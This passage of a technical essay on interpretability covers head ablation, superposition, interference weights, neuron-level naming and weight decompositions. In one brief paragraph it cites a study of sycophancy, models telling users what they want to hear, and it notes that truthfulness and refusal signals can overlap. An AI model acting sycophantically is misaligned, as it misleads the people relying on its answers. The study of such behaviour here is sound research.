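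Wang then tried the same heads on prompts with four examples of antonyms or of countries and their capitals. Ablating L11.H4 lowered the logit of the right antonym by 0.069 (95 per cent interval 0.028 to 0.109), so the head helps slightly with antonyms. Ablating it had no measurable effect on capitals. Ablating all six cancellers from the comparison rules lowered the right antonym's logit by 1.56. Those six include all three cancellers from the divisibility rules, but ablating only those three barely changed the antonym's logit. Most of the help must therefore come from the other three heads or from how the heads combine.

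The contrast between rules and antonyms isn't fair, since the measure changes along with the task, as Wang acknowledges. The measure for the rules is a difference between two logits, but for the antonyms it is a single logit, which can fall even if the probabilities stay the same. Comparing antonyms with capitals is better because both use the same measure. Removing the six cancellers lowered the logit of the correct antonym but slightly raised that of the correct capital, by at most 0.23. "Canceller" therefore names a role, and the name holds only for the tasks on which Wang tested it.

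### The same facts with a different question

Antonym and number-rule tasks differ in almost everything, including the words in the prompt. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) changed only the question in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. Their prompts describe a diagram with three possible arrows, from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, and state whether each is present. One question is whether both steps of the path from A through B to C are present, and the other is about the direct arrow from A to C.

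In each of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they chose three heads at increasing depths and one later point in the residual stream. They pushed a head's output up and down along a fixed direction and measured the response further on:

influence = (response to a push of +2 − response to a push of −2) / 4

Influence is measured in standard deviations of the activation's normal variation. In Falcon-H1 1.5B, changing from the path question to the direct one more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.011 to 0.024. Its influence on the later point in the stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035. These influences are small, but the facts were identical, so only the instruction can explain the change.

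Their second experiment had a much larger effect. The instruction now specified either fact 1 (the arrow from A to B) or fact 2 (the arrow from B to C). For Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they computed a *task vector*, the average early-layer activation under the fact 2 instruction minus the average under the fact 1 instruction. They added this vector when the instruction specified fact 1 and subtracted it when the instruction specified fact 2. On all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers, both models gave the answer for the fact that wasn't in the instruction. Random changes of the same kind never altered the answer.

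With the written instruction at fact 1, the later heads switched too. Mohapatra and Bassett measured how much a head's output changes when each fact changes, and converted the results into shares. In Gemma, the share of fact 2 rose by 79 percentage points for the second of the chosen heads and 97 points for the third. In Qwen, it rose by 69 and 92 points. A researcher who had studied only the original prompts could have named these components "fact 1 heads", which would have been wrong when the question changed.

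The name "requested-fact heads" would have covered both cases. A head that passes on whichever fact the model has marked as relevant arguably has a single function, and only its input changes. A change of role is therefore weak evidence that a head is polysemantic. The cancellers might also turn out to have one broader function, as the negative name mover heads did.

The switch extended far beyond a few heads. Mohapatra and Bassett scored all 672 heads in Gemma and all 1,600 in Qwen on a scale where 1 means that the head's response moved entirely from the requested fact to the other one. The median score in the late layers was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. Restoring the original output of either of the two chosen heads reversed only about 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of the change in the answer. Both heads, like most of the others downstream, take the choice of fact from the stream rather than determining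 it themselves.

A component's effect can depend on the state of the rest of the model even when the instruction stays the same. Mohapatra and Bassett took copies of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on diagram questions and asked the models whether two arrows were both present. The first arrow was always absent, so the right answer was always no. They then pushed one head in the direction that signals the first arrow's presence. The same push produced a squared response in a later head that was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the second arrow was present as when it was absent. The first arrow matters to the answer only when the second is present. So a measurement of a head's effect on later layers also depends on the state of those layers.

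How much this matters for prediction varies between models. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how one head responds to changes in another, both in the normal state and with the task vector added. Using the estimate from the matching state rather than the average of the two reduced the squared error of their predictions by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but only 5.0 per cent in Qwen.

### Removing heads to improve a model

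If some heads reduce a model's chance of giving the right answer, removing them should make the model better at the task. Earlier studies found special cases, such as heads in multilingual models whose removal improves performance in one language. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such heads more widely, testing three models of about 3 billion parameters on four kinds of task and removing at most three heads.

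Their search first zero-ablated every head on its own, 576 or 672 of them depending on the model, and kept the ten whose removal helped most. It then tried every combination of up to three of these ten, 175 in all, and selected the best. They measured the result on questions that had played no part in the search:

| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
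| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| Short Python programs | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

Accuracy rose in all 12 cases, and in SmolLM3 the removal eliminated 44 per cent of the arithmetic errors. Other gains are small. Qwen answered 14 more of the 1,000 arithmetic questions correctly, which could be partly due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they know little about whether the search would find the same heads with another sample of questions.

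These heads have negative necessity for the task by the usual definition, but that doesn't justify calling them "anti-arithmetic heads". Copy-suppression head 10.7 in GPT-2 small also works against the right answer in the indirect-object task, because it follows a rule that is useful on ordinary text. Training doesn't reward a model for doing well on one test, so a head that causes a few arithmetic errors may be useful elsewhere.

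### A toy model of conflict between tasks

Nguyen and colleagues worked out how training could produce such a head. In their toy model there are two tasks, which the model meets equally often. U, V and W are independent signals, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal chance. The model sees U in both tasks but needs it in only one:

- Task 1 shows U and V, and the right output is bV.
- Task 2 shows U and W, and the right output is aU + kW.

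The numbers a, b and k are positive constants. The model is a single attention layer with three heads, simplified so that each signal has one total weight and the output is the weighted sum. That total can't depend on the task. Training can set the weights on V and W to exactly b and k, because each matters to only one task. If w is the weight on U, the average squared errors are then:

error on task 1 = w²

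error on task 2 = (w − a)²

Task 1's error is lowest when w = 0, and task 2's is lowest when w = a. The slope of the combined error is 2w + 2(w − a), which is zero when w = a/2. Training therefore settles on this compromise, which leaves an error of a²/4 on each task.

Now suppose that a single head carries the whole weight on U and nothing else. Removing this head sets w to 0:

| | Task 1 error | Task 2 error | Average |
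|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model (w = a/2) | a²/4 | a²/4 | a²/4 |
| Head removed (w = 0) | 0 | a² | a²/2 |

Setting a = 2 lowers the error on task 1 from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task 2 from 1 to 4, which doubles the average error. So a model can have the lowest average error its design allows across the two tasks and still contain a head that harms one of them.

The compromise fixes only the total weight on U, so all three heads could share it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent, starting from small random weights, nearly always concentrates each signal in one head. A head's weight on a signal is a product of four trained parameters, o·v·tanh(q·k′), where k′ belongs to the head's key. When all four are small, each grows at a rate that depends on the product of the other three. The weight therefore grows fastest in the head that starts with the best combination, and once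 that head has fitted the signal, almost no error is left to train the others.

Each signal is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, independently of the others, so the head that carries U carries neither V nor W with probability (2/3)², or 4/9. Task 1 gains more often than that because it doesn't use W. Removing a head that carries both U and W still reduces task 1's error to 0, though it harms task 2 more. Removal is a problem for task 1 only when the head that carries U also carries V, so task 1 gains in at least two thirds of cases.

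This could explain the gains in the language models, but nobody has shown that it does, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. They gave the toy model ready-made signals and prevented it from mixing them. More importantly, they gave it no way to use U differently in the two tasks. Real transformers can often do this, as Gemma and Qwen did when they read different facts for different questions. The conflict would arise only where a model fails to separate two tasks or lacks the capacity to treat them differently. If conflict is why SmolLM3 does better at arithmetic without certain heads, it should do worse at something else without them. Ablating the same heads across a wide range of other tasks could reveal what.

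### Overlapping directions

Conflict can also arise within the activations. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions in it can all be perpendicular to one another, though far more can be nearly perpendicular. In *superposition*, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

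The damage from removing one of two overlapping features is easy to calculate. Let u and v be directions of length one, each standing for a feature, and let c = u·v be the cosine of the angle between them. If the first feature is present with strength r and the second with strength s, the activation is:

x = ru + sv

A later component that looks for the second feature takes the inner product with v:

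x·v = s + rc

The term rc is *interference*, a false signal from the first feature. An experimenter who wants to remove the first feature usually projects out u, subtracting everything that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x·u)u = s(v − cu)

x′·v = s(1 − c²)

The second feature has kept only a fraction 1 − c² of its own signal, even though the experimenter had no wish to affect it:

| Cosine c | Angle between the directions | Signal left along v | Signal lost |
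|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73° | 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 | 9 per cent |
| 0.7 | 46° | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | 49 per cent |

The neighbouring feature's loss grows with the square of the cosine, so a slight overlap barely weakens it, but a strong one can halve it. For example, if the two features are "expects a number" and "expects a date", removing the first could harm the handling of dates even if the two abilities share no operation.

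The same formulas show that a removal sometimes helps, because it also eliminates the interference rc. For example, if c = 0.7, the first feature has a strength of 1 and the second is absent, the later component reads the second feature's strength as 0.7 before the removal and correctly as 0 afterwards. Whether the model does better or worse overall depends on how often each feature occurs and on how the later components use them. Replacing the part along u with its average value m, instead of removing it, loses the same share of the signal and adds a constant error, because the later component then reads s(1 − c²) + mc.

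Some of the lost signal may still be recoverable. What remains of the second feature, s(v − cu), has length s√(1 − c²), which is 0.71 of the original when c = 0.7. A component that reads along this new direction would recover more than one that still reads along v. The feature disappears completely only if u and v are identical or exactly opposite. A drop in performance is therefore partly due to the rest of the model not having adjusted to the change.

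Two random directions in a large space overlap very little. In 768 dimensions their squared cosine averages 1/768, so projecting out one removes about 0.13 per cent of the other's signal. Projecting out 64 dimensions, the most that one head of GPT-2 small can write to, would remove about 8 per cent of a random feature's signal. If removing a single direction badly damages another ability, either that direction is much closer than chance to one the other ability uses, or the model needs the removed feature for both abilities. Measuring the cosine between the two directions is a simple first step in distinguishing these cases.

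### Independent signals in the same head

If c is zero, u and v are perpendicular, and projecting out u leaves v unchanged. But ablating a head deletes everything the head writes, in every direction, so it removes both signals if the head writes both, even when they are perpendicular.

A single attention head can contain several perpendicular signals. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular value decomposition in *Beyond Components* to rewrite a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part reads one direction and writes another, and the directions of different parts are perpendicular. They trained a mask that scales each part, aiming to keep the model's predictions unchanged while using few parts. In the indirect-object task, only a few parts of a name mover head mattered, and the head seemed to combine several overlapping subfunctions. Some parts remained hard to interpret, and a mask trained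 on one task can't show what the discarded parts do in other tasks.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines whether independent computations end up in separate heads. Nobody knows what the right computations are for ordinary text, so a puzzling head could be polysemantic, part of a larger mechanism, or a poor choice of unit. The paper instead trains transformers on artificial sequences that several independent hidden processes generate together, because theory specifies exactly what a model of those sequences must compute. The model must track each process separately, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts that it will do so in perpendicular subspaces of its activations, one for each process.

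The ICML paper finds that the attention heads need not follow this division, even when the representations do. The task constrains only the sum of what all the heads write into each subspace. Some heads specialise in one process, some share a process with other heads, and some contribute to several processes. The arrangement depends on the mathematical properties of the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

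A small example shows why sharing can be efficient. Suppose that to track process X, the model must add up past information with a weight of 0.7ⁿ, where n is how many tokens ago it appeared. For process Y, the weight is (−0.7)ⁿ, which has the same size but alternates in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so no single head can produce the pattern for Y. Two heads can handle both processes, apart from a scaling factor:

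- One head attends to tokens at even distances and adds what it finds to both subspaces.
- The other attends to tokens at odd distances, adds what it finds about X and subtracts what it finds about Y.

The sum in each subspace is correct, but neither head is an "X head" or a "Y head". Removing either one damages both computations, even though the computations are independent and their subspaces are perpendicular. Whether a head is specific to one computation can depend on how many heads the model has. With three heads, X could have its own head while Y is split between the other two, and an experimenter would then find one head specific to X.

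The ICML paper proposes a measure for such cases, *effective subspace attention*, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV halves write to a given subspace. In the example, it would recover the weights 0.7ⁿ for X and (−0.7)ⁿ for Y, though neither pattern appears in any single head. Using the measure requires knowing the subspaces in advance, which is much easier with artificial sequences than with English.

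Ordinary language models show signs of a similar mismatch. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies three forms of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. One form has the most compact representation, and injecting its few main directions into the residual stream reproduces nearly all of the behaviour. Yet the study found no head dedicated to it. The model computes it with heads that the other two forms also use, along with general-purpose heads in early layers. A researcher could therefore justify naming a direction after this behaviour, but not a head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small four-layer model into simple parts and likewise finds that the parts in attention layers typically span several heads.

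Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that signals for truthfulness and for refusing harmful requests overlap in some heads, so making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals.

### Connections that serve no purpose

Superposition affects a model's weights too. Suppose one component writes along one direction and a later one reads along another. The strength of the direct connection between them, called a *virtual weight*, is the inner product of the two directions. If the directions overlap by accident, the components have a connection that serves no purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters that they trained at Anthropic.

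The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Counting only the direct connections from each current token to each possible next token, there are 4,096², or about 16.8 million. The token vectors and the unembedding matrix that determine them contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set every connection independently. Getting the important ones right therefore makes some of the others wrong.

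To complete the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to follow the token "IN" with "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. A researcher who named components by their largest weights would conclude that "IN" exists to promote "utions".

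The model gets the word right because it adds several contributions together. The direct path from the current token and its position favours " Mrs", the attention heads favour "ely", and the MLP block favours "ATION". None of them ranks "E" first, but all score it fairly highly, so it has the highest total. An accidental preference in one path does little damage as long as the other paths outweigh it. An ablation could therefore mislead in another way. If an experimenter removed a path that normally outweighs a preference for "utions", the model might output it, and that error would tell us little about what the removed path was for.

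To separate useful weights from accidental ones, Turner and colleagues measured two properties:

- *Effectiveness* is how far the model's predictions move when the weight is missing, which they estimated from the KL divergence.
- *Helpfulness* is how much the model's loss rises when they remove the weight. It is negative if the loss falls.

An *interference weight* is a weight that is irrelevant or harmful. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large but about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second place. Size isn't always misleading, since the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text connect it to pieces of Chinese characters, as expected.

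The researchers wrote out about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs across the whole model. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the strongest helpful weight in their sample was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. So most accidental connections make little difference in normal operation, and this kind of entanglement may be common without being very damaging.

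These results come from a tiny model with no layer normalisation, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Larger models might limit interference better, or might have so many features that the problem is worse. Even in this model, removing the ineffective weights doesn't leave a simple set of circuits. About 48 per cent of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, and keeping only the most effective 30 per cent would still leave nearly 100 million to interpret, over 30 times as many as the model has parameters. Turner and colleagues doubt that scoring the weights better would help much. They think it more promising to describe the model in different units, in which most of the weights would be unnecessary.

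## Heads, neurons and smaller units as things to name

Describing a model in different units could also change which of its parts look entangled. If a researcher could split the line width head into smaller parts with one behaviour each, each part could be named accurately. The entanglement would then have come from the choice of unit, since the model would not have changed. But if two abilities depend on the same computation, no way of dividing the model will separate them.

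The main candidates for smaller units are neurons, sparse autoencoder features and simple pieces of the weight matrices. Since October 2026, researchers have argued over whether they abandoned neurons too soon.

### From neurons to learned features

A neuron is the smallest part in a transformer's design. It writes along a single direction, whereas a head can write along many. But Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

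The usual explanation for one neuron responding to several concepts was superposition. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, two neurons represent five concepts through combinations of their activations. Activations of 0.5 for neuron A and 0 for neuron B represent "dog", while 1 for A and 0.5 for B represent "apple". Neuron A is active in both cases, so neither word is a good name for it, and removing it would damage both concepts.

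If models work like this, the thing to name is the combination. Sparse autoencoders, which Kissane and colleagues used on attention layers, look for such combinations. They approximate a layer's activations x as a sum of features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is its strength on the current token. Training penalises both the approximation error and the features' total strength, so only a few features are active at once. There can be far more features than neurons. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe these autoencoders as the default way to handle polysemantic neurons, though they also cite results in which simple probes did better.

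One difficulty is that the features belong to a second network that imitates the language model, and the researcher chooses how many there are. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with transcoders, a related tool that imitates what an MLP block computes. When they allowed a transcoder 32,000 features instead of 4,000, it used nearly all of them, mostly by splitting broad features into narrower ones. Whether a feature should be named "dogs" or "terriers" may therefore depend on how many features the researcher allows.

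### The return to neurons

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected much of the evidence against neurons as units to name, including some he had helped publish. The early image model InceptionV1 seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

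According to a newer description in *推翻一切！* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face or the front of a car, and round shapes push its activation the other way. Cammarata also replaced 480 neurons in one layer of the model with 10 and retrained it. The 10 neurons became broader, and one merged the work of ten detectors for curves at different angles, whereas superposition predicts that each would take on a jumble of unrelated features.

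For language models, Cammarata's main estimate concerns *poles*, the two signs that a neuron's activation can have. In many recent models, a neuron compares the stream x with two learned patterns, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

output = activation × w

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so g·x works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of u·x determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector w. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model, by its most generous measure.

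Counting poles makes neurons look slightly cleaner than they are. A neuron that handles chess when its activation is positive and cooking when it is negative would count as two clean poles, but an experimenter who sets its activation to zero removes both. The experimenter can avoid this by setting the activation to zero only when it has the relevant sign, but then the clean name applies to one pole rather than the whole neuron.

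Cammarata warns against relying too much on the 90 per cent figure, because it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

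Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron comes to respond to neighbouring cases step by step. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history is plausible, but someone who sees only the finished neuron can invent a chain of associations between almost any two things. Watching neurons during training, as Cammarata has done, gives better evidence because the intermediate steps should appear in the right order.

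### Sorting a neuron's activity into modes

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), is the technical companion to the essay. They and Cammarata work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like DeepSeek-V4, this model has experts, and a *router* chooses a few of them for each token.

They don't ask whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. They group its activations by their role in the model's computation:

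1. Take the neuron's strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent, where it has most of its influence.
2. For each one, trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result.
3. Group the activations whose connections are similar. Each group is a *mode*.

By this method, most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the great majority of their effect. The rest have a few modes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

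One reported case is a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Sorting by connections gives a better reason to join or separate the two than the associations a reader might make, such as that parts of Colorado get many tornadoes or that both words end in "-ado". "Colorado neuron" is a good name for most of what the neuron does, but removing it to erase facts about Colorado might occasionally make the model handle a sentence about storms worse. An average over ordinary text would hardly show this damage, because the tornado mode is rare.

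Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder features. If so, researchers can trace a circuit through neurons without needing many more units, and they don't have to train a sparse autoencoder.

### Scoring a description

Researchers can test how well a description of a unit predicts the unit's behaviour. Feldhus and Kopf describe the standard method, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description. Another model sees only the description and a new text, and guesses the neuron's activation on every token. The description's score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher.

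A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple function, that the description is poor, or that the guessing model guesses badly. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may partly reflect the guessing model's skill at matching patterns. The neurons alone therefore can't explain the jump from a handful of interpretable neurons in 2023 to a large majority in 2026.

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that ran experiments on a neuron before describing it. They then scored the descriptions in several ways:

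- *Detection*: a judge model predicts whether the neuron will be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- *Simulation*: the judge predicts the activation token by token, and the predicted values replace the real ones. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
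- *Input synthesis*: a model writes new text from the description. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is a fairly easy test. For the Colorado neuron, the description "American states" would probably pass, because few random passages mention any state. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The simulation result is more convincing because it measures an effect on the model, so errors count for more where the neuron has a larger effect.

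All three scores concern *when* a neuron is active. In the simulation, the predicted activation multiplies the neuron's output vector, so the test doesn't require a description of what that vector does. A description could therefore score well on all three and still omit what the neuron contributes to the answer.

### The neuron that adds "John"

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neuron 2760 of layer 28 adds "John" both when a prompt asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, does not mention John.

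The neuron is clearly polysemantic in its inputs, since password cracking and the New Testament have nothing to do with each other, but its output has one clear function. Researchers can use an *input-based* name to predict when the neuron will be active, and an *output-based* name to predict what will change if they activate or remove it. They need both to predict the side effects of an ablation.

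Shone and Dunlap used the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to find out what neurons write. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the average to translate a vector inside the model into the words it favours. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy values from some positions corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version of the lens. The accuracy of an output-based name therefore also depends on the method used to interpret the output.

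Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This supports output-based names, but it doesn't show that 99 per cent of neurons have one job, because the figure counts cases rather than neurons. The "John" neuron, for example, adds only one concept on each of its two prompts, so neither case counts towards the 1 per cent.

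They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. A name based on a neuron's output would be of little use if "John" in layer 28 meant something else two layers later.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed push on the model's output that applies only in certain contexts. The phrase describes both what activates a neuron and what it writes, and they chose neurons by both. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The names were therefore accurate enough to use for choosing useful neurons, and few names in this field have been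 tested this way.

### Objections from scale and from the choice of texts

Tigges and colleagues support their case by measuring sparsity. In the experts that the router chose for each token, they kept the 320 most active neurons out of 4,096 and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss rose by just 2.9 per cent.

The most detailed reply came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study of 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed every model the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token. In *dense* models, which have no experts, the results were:

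| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. A researcher could report the same data as growing sparsity or growing complexity.

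Part of the rise may come from the study setting its limit at 2.9 per cent of a model's original loss. Larger models start with a lower loss, so their limit is smaller. If one model has a loss of 3 and another a loss of 2, the first model's loss can rise by 0.087 but the second's by only 0.058. The test is therefore stricter for larger models, though this seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

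The same study questions the original figure of 92.2 per cent. Tigges and colleagues had not applied their rule to a shared expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, the rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons rather than 7.8. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 per cent.

It also suggests that the router makes neurons in the experts look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons can be active only on the tokens the router sends to that expert. In two other models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. But inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

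These results don't contradict Cammarata's estimate, because the 23-model study counts how many neurons a prediction needs, while Cammarata judges whether each neuron has one job. A model could need 286,000 neurons for every token, and each of them could still have a clear name. The study is evidence against the idea that larger models will be easier to understand as a whole. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent estimate separately.

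The choice of texts is a more direct reason to doubt the names. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of a model's parts should predict what happens in new situations, and that whether it does depends on which texts the researchers sampled. The post suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, system prompts, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt.

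The results can't include a mode that no text in the sample triggers, and a smaller sample could easily miss a rare one such as the tornado mode. Input synthesis partly addresses this by producing text outside the corpus. But that text is based on the description, so it covers only what the researchers already believe about the neuron. The 90 and 1 per cent figures are best read as describing the texts sampled. Unusual prompts could reveal more jobs per neuron, but nobody has yet published the comparison.

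### Pieces of weight that cross several heads

Neurons exist only in MLP blocks, so even if their names are reliable, attention layers need another unit. Bushnaq and colleagues cut up the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called *subcomponents*, plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + remainder

Each subcomponent reads from one direction v and writes along one direction u. Many different sets of subcomponents can add up to the same weights, so training selects a set in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible on any given token. The others must be removable in any combination without changing the output. To enforce this, the method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most and trains against them.

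The strict rule handles parts that cancel each other out, like Wang's writers and cancellers. If such parts were only ever removed together, they would seem to do nothing, but removing either one alone reveals its effect.

In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 active on each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the transcoders had used as many units as they were given. This is some evidence that the number of parts depends on the model rather than on the tool.

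Many subcomponents in the attention layers are easy to describe. One responds to words such as "and" and "or", and another to the word "it". Every query and key subcomponent in the second layer spans more than one head. One head in that layer mostly attends to the token just before the current one, and researchers would normally call it a *previous token head*, but several other heads also do this to some extent.

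Bushnaq and colleagues traced attention to recent tokens to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that extend across the heads. Removing the interaction between the two eliminated this behaviour in every head that had attended strongly to recent tokens. Ablating the previous token head would remove only part of the behaviour, along with anything else the head does. The head is the wrong unit here, and a better division of the same weights reduces the apparent entanglement.

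Some subcomponents also seem to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input matches the direction v positively or negatively. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as a failure of the method, while Cammarata would count the same arrangement in a neuron as two clean poles. They differ in how they count, so a percentage of clean units depends heavily on the counting rules.

The description is also incomplete. When the model runs with only the subcomponents that the method marks as important on each token, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level it had reached after 12 per cent of its training. A longer search for harmful combinations still finds some that ruin the output. The names may therefore describe the decomposition more accurately than the model.

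Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, uses the number of subcomponents to support treating neurons as units. The four-layer model has 12,288 neurons but fewer than 10,000 live subcomponents, even including those in attention. If its MLP blocks performed many more computations than they have neurons, one would expect more subcomponents. Subcomponents that do two jobs weaken this argument, because counting them understates the number of computations.

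Linsefors, who also worked on the decomposition, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. In this model, as in GPT-2 small, each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If this is right, researchers could find neurons with clean names whose outputs still overlap in the stream.

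### From named parts to a named group

Smaller units tend to have clearer names, but an ability needs more of them. The four-layer model has 24 attention heads, few enough to list on a page. At 205 subcomponents per token, an account of how it processes a 20-token sentence could include 4,100 uses of a subcomponent before anyone removes the irrelevant ones. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so each can be interpreted even though the fact is spread across many of them.

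A researcher who wants to talk about the ability must group these parts, and naming the group makes a new claim that accurate names for the members aren't enough to establish. For small groups, the name can follow from the mechanism. In the four-layer model, one query subcomponent responds to forms of the verb "to be" and one key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they make a head attend from the verb to the preceding "it", so "detector of *it is*" describes the pair but neither subcomponent alone.

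With a thousand neurons, nobody can work out the group's function from its connections in this way. Researchers usually name the group after a test that it harms when removed, so the name describes an ability, as "math heads" does, and raises the same questions about random sets and neighbouring tasks. The risk of a lucky selection is also greater, since Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons to choose from and only 1,024 heads. Even a group that passes may contain only a small share of the neurons that matter, because most of those that mattered for a typical prompt in Li and Subramani's experiments were outside the task's circuit.

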